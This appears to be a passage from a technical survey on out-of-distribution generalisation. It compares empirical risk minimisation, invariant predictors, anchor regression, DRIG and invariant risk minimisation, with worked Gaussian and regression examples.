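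Often nobody chooses the environments in response to the classifier, and the average error over future environments is then the more natural measure. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM already addresses this average. It can also lead to the optimal invariant predictor. Suppose the spurious means come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so that μ and −μ are equally likely at any given variance. If we pool data from very many such environments, the spurious features of examples labelled +1 follow a mixture of Gaussians with means μ_e, and those of examples labelled −1 follow a mixture with means −μ_e. By symmetry the two mixtures are identical, so the pooled spurious features are independent of the label. ERM therefore gives them no weight, even without an invariance constraint, although they may be highly informative within each environment.

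The cancellation is incomplete when there are few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that if the environments' spurious means are sufficiently orthogonal, ERM might ignore features that are not predictive across all of them. To check how quickly this happens as environments are added, suppose there are E environments and E spurious features of variance 1, where feature i has mean 2 in environment i and mean 0 elsewhere. Pooled least squares then gives each spurious feature 2/E times the weight on z_c from the running example.

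| Number of environments | Relative weight on each spurious feature | Error in training environments | Error if the spurious means reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 11.8% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 15.4% | 17.3% |

Minimising average error and minimising worst-case error give different classifiers when the distribution of spurious means is not centred on zero. Suppose there is one spurious feature with variance 1, and its mean varies across environments as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. In the pooled data the feature has class means 1 and −1 and variance 2, so the best weights are 2 on z_c and 1 on the spurious feature. The average error is 11.0%, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. The invariant predictor does better in only about 22% of environments, those where the spurious mean is below 0.24. But the pooled classifier is no better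 than chance where the spurious mean is −2, and worse than chance where it is lower, so whether to use the feature depends on how much these rare environments matter.

### The regression counterpart

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove a similar worst-case result for predicting a number. Let S be an invariant set of variables. The result covers every distribution in which Y has the same conditional distribution given S as in the training data, subject to a technical condition on densities. Among continuous functions of all the inputs, the conditional mean of Y given S minimises the largest expected squared loss over these distributions.

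For any competing predictor f and any allowed distribution Q, the proof constructs another allowed distribution under which f's loss is at least as large as the loss of the conditional mean given S under Q. The new distribution keeps the joint distribution of Y and the variables in S, and keeps the distribution of the other variables, but makes the two groups independent. It is allowed because it still has the required conditional distribution of Y given S. The other variables now don't help predict Y, so f's loss is at least as large as the conditional mean's. The conditional mean's loss is the same as it was under Q, because it depends only on the joint distribution of Y and the variables in S.

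Shuffling the other variables across examples in a sample has this effect. In the earlier three-variable regression with s = 10, the least-squares rule that uses both X1 and X2 has a mean squared error of 0.91. If we shuffle X2, the same rule's error rises to 35.6, compared with 10 for predicting that Y equals X1 and 20 for always predicting 0.

The theorem does not determine which invariant set S to use, because the set of allowed distributions depends on S. If S is empty, always predicting the mean of Y is optimal over all distributions that share Y's overall distribution. If the conditional of Y given both X1 and X2 will persist, using both is optimal. The choice depends on which conditional will hold in the test environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that this cannot be tested with the training data. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that the choice can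 be difficult even when the stable variables are known. If the only allowed shifts are changes in how the unstable variables depend on their causes, using all the stable variables may give a higher worst-case error than using some of them.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare averages, in a model where X is stable and Z = γY + noise, with γ different in each environment. If γ has mean zero and variance τ² across environments, the expected squared loss of the rule aX + cZ, averaged over γ, is

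E(Y − aX)² + c²(τ²·Var(Y) + v),

where v is the variance of the noise in Z. The terms linear in γ have averaged out, so any non-zero c increases the loss. But pooled least squares usually chooses a non-zero c, because the values of γ in a few training environments rarely average exactly zero. Suppose X and both noise terms have variance 1, and two training environments have γ = 2 and γ = −1. The pooled rule then has c = 0.087. With τ² = 4, its average loss is 1.07, compared with 1 for the invariant rule. The difference is small, but in an environment with γ = −10 the pooled rule's loss is 4.3. If γ has a non-zero mean, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the invariant rule wins on average once the variance of γ is large enough.

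Their results on real data also depended on how much the environments differed. On gene-deletion data, using an invariant subset led to fewer severe errors than pooling when the gene disturbed at test time was not a cause of the target. On a dataset of schools, it did no better or worse than pooling, which they attribute to the schools being too similar.

### A more general condition

The proof by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does not apply directly to the Gaussian classification model, because it makes z_e independent of the label while keeping its overall distribution. This gives z_e a two-peaked mixture in each class, but the model allows only a single Gaussian per class. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) prove optimality under a weaker condition, which they call controllability, that covers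 the model.

Let h(X) be a feature, possibly a non-linear function of the whole input, such that Y has the same conditional distribution given h(X) in every environment. Controllability requires that every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which h(X) has the same distribution and the rest of the input adds no information about Y. Under this condition, the conditional mean of Y given h(X) minimises the worst-case risk for losses including squared loss and cross-entropy. The distribution of the rest of the input may change in the modified environment, which the earlier proof did not allow. In the Gaussian model, h(X) is z_c, and a single environment with spurious mean zero is the modified version of all the others.

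The proof compares an arbitrary predictor f with the conditional mean in three steps:

- In the modified environment, replace f(X) by its average given h(X). Because the loss is convex and the rest of the input says nothing more about Y, this cannot increase the risk.
- The averaged predictor depends only on h(X), so the conditional mean of Y given h(X) has a risk at least as low.
- The conditional mean has the same risk in the original and the modified environment, because h(X) and Y have the same joint distribution in both.

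Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate the condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and lighting in a studio and photograph the same dog against a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help to identify it. If the possible environments include such studio pictures, the best worst-case predictor uses only the animal's appearance. If every animal is in its natural habitat, the background always helps and the condition fails. The set of environments can also be too broad. If it includes complete darkness, the animal's appearance doesn't help predict the label there, so appearance is no longer an invariant feature.

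Kühne and colleagues prove related results for the stable blanket, which consists of Y's direct causes and its usable effects. They fix the set of possible environments, whereas Rojas-Carulla and colleagues let it depend on the chosen variables. The set need not contain an environment in which the variables outside the stable blanket add nothing, as long as it contains environments that come arbitrarily close.

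They also give an example in which the reliability of a feature X1 varies between environments, but X1 never becomes useless or misleading. The label Y is a fair coin toss. The environment controls a binary variable X2, which may depend on Y. When X2 is 0, X1 is an exact copy of Y, and when X2 is 1, X1 is a copy that is wrong with probability p, where p is below one half. The stable blanket is empty, so the predictor based on it always gives a probability of 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that gives the label shown by X1 a probability of 1 when X2 is 0, and 1 − p when X2 is 1, has an error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 when p is 0.1. Ignoring X1 is therefore a mistake even in the worst case.

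## When is it better to keep the spurious features?

If the spurious features always point the same way and only their strength varies, the classifier with the best worst-case performance keeps them, but with reduced weight. The proof for symmetric shifts doesn't cover this case because it requires either an environment in which the spurious features are useless or pairs of environments that cancel.

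Suppose the spurious mean μ_e can lie anywhere within distance ρ of a centre a, that ρ is less than ‖a‖, and that the variance σ_e² is fixed. The possible mean closest to zero is then p = (1 − ρ/‖a‖)a, which has length ‖a‖ − ρ. The spurious features are least informative in that environment, and two facts make its Bayes classifier worst-case optimal:

- No classifier has a lower error in environment p, so none has a lower worst-case error than the Bayes classifier's error there.
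- The Bayes classifier of p makes no more errors anywhere else in the ball. Its spurious weights are 2p/σ_e², so μ_e enters its signal only through p·μ_e, which is smallest at μ_e = p.

The argument covers non-linear classifiers and unbalanced classes. It also works for any closed convex set of means, where p is the point in the set nearest to zero.

The optimal classifier therefore treats the spurious mean as having length ‖a‖ − ρ. Its weights are 2μ_c/σ_c² on the invariant features and 2(‖a‖ − ρ)/σ_e² in the direction of a. With balanced classes its worst-case error is F(−R), where

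R² = ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + (‖a‖ − ρ)²/σ_e².

When ρ reaches ‖a‖, the spurious weight reaches zero and the optimal invariant predictor is best.

The table uses the invariant feature of the running example and one spurious feature with variance 1 and a mean centred on 2.

| Radius ρ | Weight on z_c | Weight on the spurious feature | Worst-case error | Error at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
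| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 or more | 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

At ρ = 1, keeping the spurious feature halves the worst-case error. The Bayes classifier of the centre, which ignores shifts, has a worst-case error of 9.0%, so most of the gain comes from using the feature rather than from allowing for shifts.

The guarantee depends on the radius being right. The classifier designed for ρ = 1 beats the optimal invariant predictor when the spurious mean is above about 0.41. It does no better than chance at a mean of −1, and it errs 76% of the time at −2.

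### Bounded shifts in regression

Anchor regression makes a similar compromise when the target is a number. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data include an anchor A, a source of variation that none of the other variables influences. It might be the batch, place or period an observation came from. For a coefficient vector b, the method splits the residual Y − Xᵀb into the part that A predicts linearly, written P_A(Y − Xᵀb), and the remainder. It then minimises

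E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

If A records the environment and all variables are centred, the first part is the average residual in each environment. A large γ therefore penalises predictions that are too high on average in one environment and too low in another.

At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0, the method removes the influence of A from X and Y before fitting. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects when there are hidden common causes (provided A influences Y only through X).

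Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural equation model, this objective is exactly a worst-case error. Let the anchor shift the variables by MA, where M is a fixed matrix. The objective then equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts v with

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where B ⪯ C means that C − B has no negative eigenvalues. These shifts have the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and γ sets their permitted size. With a single anchor, they can be up to √γ times its typical effect.

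In their worked example, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden variable. The equations are X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noise terms are standard normal. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. A coefficient above 1 also exploits the fact that a high X suggests a high H. Minimising the objective gives

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared error is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1.

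| γ | Coefficient b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift size, but it is the worst choice when there is no shift. Setting γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to √5 (about 2.24) and gives a lower error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.46.

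Here the excess over 1 never reaches zero, while in the classification example the spurious weight is zero from ρ = 2 onward. Shifting X makes it a poorer indicator of H but never reverses their association. In the classification model, the changing μ_e is the link between label and feature, so a large enough change can reverse that link.

The causal coefficient can be a poor choice even for large shifts if they act on the hidden variable H. In the same model, shifting H by t gives the causal coefficient an error of 5 + 4t², compared with 3 + t² for a coefficient of 2. If the anchor acts on H instead of X in the training data, anchor regression has coefficient (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 2 to 3 as γ grows, away from the causal value of 1. A coefficient of 3 cancels the influence of H on the residual, so the error is 5 for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report that, in a comparison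 with shifts in a hidden variable, the direct causal effect did worse than least squares at every strength of shift.

### Which shifts the training data can teach

Anchor regression with environment labels uses only differences in averages between environments. In the three-variable regression from the first section, every variable has mean zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares rule for every γ.

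Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses differences in variance. They call it Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG). It needs a reference environment, labelled 0, in which the noise is smallest. Formally, if S^e is the matrix of second moments of the noise in environment e, then S^0 ⪯ S^e for every e. DRIG minimises

R^0(b) + γ Σ_e ω_e (R^e(b) − R^0(b)),

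where the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. For larger γ, it penalises a predictor for doing worse in the other environments than in the reference.

Shen and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural equation model with fixed coefficients, the DRIG solution minimises the worst-case error over all new noise whose second-moment matrix is at most S^0 + γ Σ_e ω_e (S^e − S^0). If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two dimensions, whereas DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the noise in all variables grew.

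In their first example, the reference environment has Y = 2X + noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A second environment adds to X an independent shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. With γ = 5 and equal weights, the coefficient is 2.24 for anchor regression and 2.12 for DRIG. Anchor regression has a lower error than the causal coefficient of 2 until the mean square of a new shift reaches 3.25, and DRIG does until it reaches 7.25. When there is no shift, DRIG has a slightly higher error than anchor regression (0.89 instead of 0.82), compared with 1 for the causal coefficient.

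A large γ does not always lead to the invariant predictor. The next table shows the results of DRIG with unlimited γ on the three-variable regression, in which X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Except where noted, X1 and the noise in Y have variance 10 and the noise in X2 has variance 1.

| Difference between the two training environments | Limiting weight on X1 | Limiting weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
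| X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10, then 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Only X1 changes, from variance 10 to 20 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Only the noise in X2 changes, from variance 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last pair of environments leads to the predictor that ignores X2. With the first pair, DRIG at a given γ is the least-squares rule for s = 10 + 5γ, and X2 becomes the better predictor of Y as s grows. In the limit of large γ, DRIG predicts that Y equals X2, with a mean squared error of 1 for any s. This rule is sensible if s may grow, but it would fail if the equation for X2 changed, and neither training environment contained such a change. Shen and colleagues prove that the limit is the causal coefficient vector if the interventions vary all the inputs sufficiently and do not act directly on Y or the hidden variables. The first pair violates the second condition.

 

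Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, need neither a reference environment nor a linear model of how the data arose. They require two environments with finite second moments. Let G₊ and G_Δ be the sum and the difference of the two matrices E[XXᵀ], and let Z₊ and Z_Δ be the sum and the difference of the two vectors E[XY]. Let |G_Δ| be G_Δ with its eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values, which deals with cases where each environment is the more variable one in some direction. If β* solves G_Δβ* = Z_Δ, the estimator is

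β_γ = (G₊ + γ|G_Δ|)⁻¹(Z₊ + γ|G_Δ|β*).

At γ = 0 this estimator is pooled least squares, and if G_Δ is invertible, it approaches β* as γ grows. For every γ, it minimises the worst-case error over a set of distributions whose second moments are bounded by the pooled moments plus γ times a term built from the observed differences.

Berarducci and colleagues treat causality as a separate question. The limit β* is the causal coefficient vector if three conditions hold:

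- the mean of Y given its direct causes is linear and the same in every environment;
- the expected product of each input and the causal residual is also the same in every environment;
- G_Δ is invertible.

With s = 10 and s = 20, the second condition fails, because the expected product of X2 and the noise in Y is s. The formula again gives β* = (0, 1).

One test of the regularised estimator used gene activity in single human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and 1,120 cells in which experimenters had intervened on one of four predictor genes. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of 417 new interventions, mostly by small margins, while the regularised estimator had larger gains in a few. With only 100 cells from each training environment, that share fell to about 23%. By a rough classification, 121 of the new environments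 were within the range that pooled least squares already covers, and the chosen γ extended the guarantee to only 77 more. The full-data result is therefore weak evidence against regularisation under large shifts, since few of the test shifts were in the additional range that regularisation covers.

### Making environments from one dataset

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) use data from only one environment. They assume that Y = g(X) + noise, where g is the causal function and the noise is independent of g(X). The average squared error of g is then the same whether its predictions are high or low. Reweighting the data according to g's predictions, for instance by keeping only examples with predictions below a threshold, creates a synthetic environment in which this error should not change.

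Their method adds λ times a penalty to the mean squared error. The penalty averages the squared difference between the error below each threshold and the overall error. Yang and colleagues prove that the sum equals a worst-case error over reweightings of this kind. This worst case penalizes larger reweightings, but less as λ grows. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches g if no other function with constant error makes predictions that correlate with the noise.

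This condition fails for jointly Gaussian data whenever least squares differs from the causal function. The least-squares residual is then independent of the inputs, so the penalty is zero and the method returns least squares for every λ. Yang and colleagues therefore used noise with two peaks in their linear simulation. The target was 2X1 plus noise, and X2 was an effect of the target. Least squares had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data and between 8.93 and 13.86 after changes to X2. With λ at one million, the error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 both with and without those changes. The method worked less well with a neural network on a non-linear version, where the error after the strongest change fell from 5.01 to 2.30 at best, compared with about 1 for the causal function.

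With several real environments, the same check can work for Gaussian data. Yang and colleagues apply the penalty within each environment and derive the equation that a linear rule must satisfy. For the three-variable regression with weights β₁ and β₂, writing k = β₁ + β₂, it becomes

s[β₂ + k(1 − k) − β₂²] = β₂².

The condition holds at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if β₂ = 0 and k = 1 (k = 0 gives a constant prediction, which they exclude). So the penalty selects X1 from the same two environments that lead DRIG to X2. Using X2 as the prediction of Y gives the same overall error at every s, but within each environment the error is larger at extreme predictions, because the noise in X2 is part of the prediction. The two methods hold different things constant, and we cannot tell from the data alone which of them will stay constant in future. Yang and colleagues also combine the two penalties,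 and on the gene data the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

### Features that other people can change

Sometimes a user knows which features are open to change, even without knowing by how much. Kühne and colleagues study this situation as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then intervenes on certain features. The stable blanket, introduced earlier, has an exact definition here. It contains:

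- the direct causes of Y;
- the direct effects of Y that the follower cannot change, either directly or by changing another direct effect upstream of them;
- the other direct causes of those effects.

In the three-variable regression, the stable blanket is X1 and X2 if nobody can intervene on X2, and X1 alone otherwise.

If the follower wants to maximise the leader's error, a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as good for the leader as one based on the direct causes. The same is true if the follower wants to raise or lower the prediction, subject to a penalty that doesn't depend on the predictor. For other goals, the predictor based on the direct causes can be better.

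Kühne and colleagues prove worst-case optimality among all predictors under two further conditions. The follower must be able to replace every changeable direct effect of Y with pure noise, and every direct effect of Y downstream of a changeable one must itself be changeable. Their coin-toss example in the previous section violates the second condition, because X1 is a direct effect of Y and lies downstream of X2, but the follower cannot set X1 directly.

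These conditions require strong interventions. In a linear Gaussian simulation with a limit on the follower's intervention, predicting from the stable blanket gave a constant error, lower than that from the direct causes. Using all variables gave a lower error than either when the limit was tight, but that error rose sharply as the limit was relaxed.

Kühne and colleagues describe a real case from US credit scoring. Some companies charge applicants a fee to add them, in name only, to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. This improves the applicants' credit records but doesn't make them more likely to repay. One such account moves an estimated 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher category. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore accounts of this type, but after warnings that this might break lending rules, it reduced their weight instead. Ignoring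 them would not have significantly changed overall accuracy, but it would have made scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

### Deciding after seeing the new inputs

A user who can wait for unlabelled data from the new environment may not have to decide in advance whether to keep the spurious features. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) considers a case in which a cause of the target is missing from the data and a spurious feature acts as a proxy for it. In the paper's example, Y = C1 + C2 + noise and X = C1 − C2 + noise, where all the terms have variance 1 and C1 is unobserved. Without shifts in the training data, least squares on C2 and X has an error of 1.5, compared with 2 for C2 alone. If the variance of the noise in X grows to q, the error of the predictor that uses X becomes 1.25 + q/4, so including X gives a lower error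 as long as q is below 3.

The user can detect this change without labels, because the variance of X minus the variance of C2 is 1 + q. Zuo and Wang's method learns such rules from many training environments. It fits one predictor for each subset of features on the pooled data, then learns to choose among the subsets using summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations.

No rule of this kind makes the right choice under every shift. Adding noise of variance 8 to C1 or to X has the same effect on the distribution of the inputs, C2 and X. If the noise is in C1, the error is 3.5 with X and 10 without it, so it is better to keep X. If the noise is in X, the error is 3.5 with X and 2 without it, so it is better to drop X.

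In the Gaussian classification model, unlabelled inputs are more useful. With balanced classes, the covariance between z_c and z_e is μ_cμ_eᵀ, so a user who can isolate z_c and knows μ_c can work out μ_e, including its sign. In environment 1 of the running example, the covariance between z_c and the first spurious feature is 2, and after a reversal it is −2. The user could then switch to the Bayes classifier for the reversed environment, which would reduce the error rate from 15.9% to 1.3%. This method requires z_c and z_e to be independent given the label, since correlated noise would also contribute to the covariance.

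The gains on real data have been modest. Zuo and Wang predicted bicycle rentals from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares. Anchor regression had the same error as least squares because its selected γ was always 1. Invariant causal prediction found no usable variables and had an error of 47.4. A model whose coefficients could all vary with the summaries did best, at 30.4. On census data from 51 US states and territories, both adaptive methods improved on least squares by less than 1%. With a simpler summary of the inputs, the fully flexible model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

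### Strict invariance or bounded robustness

Strict invariance has the advantage of requiring no estimate of how large future shifts will be. Every bounded method has a parameter for the size of the shift, and the size of future shifts cannot be determined from training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that, without data from the new environment, the user must use subject knowledge to choose γ.

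The case for bounded robustness is that very large shifts may be rare, and protecting against them makes predictions much less accurate under smaller shifts. Zuo and Wang cite several comparisons in which predictors restricted to causal features often failed to beat ERM. They also cite the objection that many benchmarks favour ERM because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact. Both can be true, in which case the comparisons are informative about applications with similar shifts but provide little evidence about shifts that reverse the correlations.

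Whether to keep the spurious features depends mainly on whether their link to the label can vanish or reverse. In the Gaussian model with fixed variance and a convex set of possible means, the worst-case optimal classifier depends only on the least informative environment. If the spurious mean is zero in that environment, the classifier should drop the spurious features, regardless of the size of the other shifts. If the link can weaken but always keeps its direction, it is better to give the features some weight.

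The user also needs to know which mechanisms will change. A large γ protects against stronger versions of the differences between the training environments, so those environments should differ in the way that future ones will. If the training data come from hospitals with different patients, but the expected change is a new scanner, increasing γ may make the model rely more on features that the scanner affects, as it did with X2 above.

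If average error matters more than the worst case, the choice also depends on the probability of a reversal. If the spurious mean will be either 2 or −2, the classifier designed for ρ = 1 at the start of this section has an error of 1.7% in the first case and 76% in the second. On average, it therefore beats the optimal invariant predictor if the probability of a reversal is below about 19%. A smaller spurious weight would extend that range, and at any probability below one half, some positive weight gives a lower average error than no weight.

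A few labelled examples from the new environment can replace some of this guesswork. Shen and colleagues extend DRIG to choose its parameters from such examples. In their example, a hospital wants to predict patients' heart rates 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The hospital has new patients' inputs immediately, but because of the delay, the few outcomes it has measured so far are not enough to fit a reliable model from scratch.

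## What does invariant risk minimisation ask for?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Unlike invariant causal prediction, it does not search through subsets of the observed variables, so it also applies when the inputs are mixtures of the features. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as a constrained optimisation problem:

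minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄.

The featurizer Φ turns the input into features and the classifier w turns the features into a prediction, so the complete predictor is w∘Φ. (The literature calls w a classifier even when the target is a number.) The sum is the total training risk, and minimising it without the constraint would be ERM. The constraint requires that, in each training environment, no other classifier using the same features does better than w. For example, fitting a new classifier on these features to environment 1 alone should not improve on w there. A predictor that satisfies the constraint in all training environments is called feasible.

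In the running example, a featurizer that returns z_c is feasible because the best weight on z_c is 2 in both environments. Returning all three features is infeasible because the best weights are (2; 4, 0) in one environment and (2; 0, 3) in the other. The risk term rules out feasible but useless featurizers, such as one that returns a constant.

### The expected label has to agree

For the usual losses, the constraint is a statement about expected labels. Suppose the features take the value h. With squared loss, predicting q costs on average

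Var(Y | h) + (E[Y | h] − q)²,

so the best prediction is the conditional mean E[Y | h]. With logistic loss, if the label is +1 with probability p given h and the classifier says q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative in q is zero only at q = p. For labels of +1 and −1, p in turn determines the expected label, 2p − 1. In both cases, then, one classifier can be optimal in two environments exactly when E[Y | Φ = h] is the same in both, for every h that occurs in both.

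A binary label's expected value determines its whole distribution, so the constraint means that the label is independent of the environment given the features, as Lopez-Paz notes for cross-entropy loss. For a numerical target, only the mean has to agree across environments, so IRM can handle the three-variable regression with s = 10 and s = 20, where invariant causal prediction rejected every set.

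The features do not need the same distribution in every environment either. Many methods for domain adaptation (adjusting a model to a new data source) do require this. Here it would be a mistake, because the only linear combination of X1 and X2 with the same distribution at s = 10 and s = 20 is the one that is always zero. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), uses a similar example to make the point that X1 is useful because the prediction from X1 to Y is stable, whether or not the distribution of X1 is.

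All of this assumes that w can be any function. The practical version of IRM allows only linear classifiers, so only the best linear classifiers have to agree across environments. This restriction makes no difference for linear featurizers in the Gaussian models, because the conditional mean or log-odds is linear, apart from a constant. It can matter for non-Gaussian data.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

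The problem is hard to solve as stated because checking one featurizer means solving an inner optimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, multiplied by a number λ, that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment. Finding a penalty that works takes some care.

With squared loss and a linear w, the best classifier in environment e is the least-squares solution w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and w_e. To see what goes wrong, take the three-variable regression with the featurizer (X1, cX2) and the classifier w = (1, 0). The prediction is X1 whatever c is, and c only controls whether X2 is available. At c = 0 it is not available, and w is optimal. At any other c, the best weights are 1/(s + 1) and s/(c(s + 1)), and the squared distance from w is

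(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c approaches zero this grows without limit, and then it drops to zero at c = 0 itself. A training method that follows the slope would move away from the value we want. For large c the penalty keeps falling. (Arjovsky and colleagues say it approaches zero. By the formula, it approaches 0.83 at s = 10, but it still favours a larger c.)

Inverting the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] causes the trouble, so the second penalty avoids the inversion. A classifier is optimal for squared loss exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. The penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two sides. In the example it is c²s², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

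| Penalty for w = (1, 0) at s = 10 | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the best classifier | 0 | 83.5 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| Squared violation of the normal equations | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Excess risk | 0 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021) propose the third candidate, in the last row, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*. It is the excess risk of w compared with the best classifier on the same features. They also refit w to the pooled data for each featurizer, instead of holding it at one value. Excess risk is arguably the most faithful measure of the violation. Rescaling X2 does not change how well it predicts, so the excess risk is the same for every c except zero. But for the same reason, it gives no slope to follow toward c = 0 in this example. The normal-equation penalty has a slope only because it depends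 on the scale of the features, which also means that a featurizer returning X2/1000 incurs almost no penalty.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

The dependence on scale is a problem if training can adjust both Φ and w. Multiplying the features by γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². With a small enough γ, any predictor, including the ERM solution, has a penalty close to zero.

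Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. This loses nothing, because the featurizer can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. They then observe that w = (1, 0, …, 0) is a valid choice. Only the first feature then affects the prediction, so the featurizer may as well return a single number, with w = 1. Now Φ is the complete predictor, and the objective, called IRMv1, is

minimise Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (D^e)²] over Φ,

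where D^e is the derivative of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1. As *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes it, this is a single-level approximation to IRM, with no inner problem left to solve.

The derivative measures how the risk in environment e changes when we multiply every prediction by a number slightly above 1. For a convex loss, it is zero exactly when no rescaling of the predictions would lower that risk. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses this fact to restate the constraint. With squared loss and prediction f, the derivative is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]), which is zero when a regression of Y on f without an intercept has slope 1. On finite data, squaring a noisy derivative would overstate the penalty, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two separate random batches.

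The differences that this penalty measures can be small. The pooled least-squares rule from the first section puts weights 1/16 and 15/16 on X1 and X2. Shrinking its predictions by 1.5% would improve them at s = 10, and enlarging them by 0.8% would improve them at s = 20. The derivatives are 0.59 and −0.59, so their squares add up to 0.69. Its total training risk is 1.9, compared with 30 for the invariant rule. The invariant rule therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 41.

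### Which linear predictors are feasible

It may seem that reducing the features to a single number gives up most of the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, it does not. Let v be the weights of a linear predictor and ∇R^e(v) the gradient of its risk in environment e, and suppose that the risks are convex and differentiable. Their theorem says that v can be split into a linear featurizer and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

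vᵀ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every training environment e.

Both directions have short proofs:

- Suppose such a split exists. The predictors that one can build from the features form a linear subspace, and v is the best of them in every environment. The gradient at v must then be orthogonal to the whole subspace, or a small step within it would lower the risk. Since v itself lies in the subspace, the gradient is orthogonal to v.
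- Suppose the gradient is orthogonal to v in every environment. Use the single feature vᵀx, with w = 1. The only predictors one can build from it are multiples of v. Along this line the risk is convex and has slope zero at v, so v is the best multiple everywhere.

Searching only one-dimensional featurizers therefore misses no feasible linear predictor. Higher-dimensional featurizers still matter for the theory, because the conditions for feasibility to carry over to new environments are easier to meet when the same predictor also works with a richer set of features.

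For squared loss, the gradient is 2(E[XXᵀ]v − E[XY]), and the condition becomes

vᵀE[XXᵀ]v = vᵀE[XY].

Let b be the least-squares solution in that environment. Completing the square gives

(v − b/2)ᵀE[XXᵀ](v − b/2) = bᵀE[XXᵀ]b/4,

which is an ellipsoid centred halfway between zero and b, and passing through both. Each environment contributes one ellipsoid, and the feasible predictors are the points that lie on all of them. Zero is always one of these points.

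The Gaussian classification model has a similar condition for logistic loss. With balanced classes, the best multiple of a linear score is the one whose variance, given the label, is twice its mean in class +1. In the running example, the optimal invariant predictor 2z_c has mean 2 and variance 4, so it satisfies this condition. Since the variance is quadratic in the weights and the mean is linear, the condition also describes an ellipsoid.

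### Solving the three-variable regression

In the three-variable regression, the second moments of the inputs are E[X1²] = s, E[X1X2] = s and E[X2²] = 2s + 1, and their products with the target are E[X1Y] = s and E[X2Y] = 2s. The condition on the weights v1 and v2 is therefore

s(v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0.

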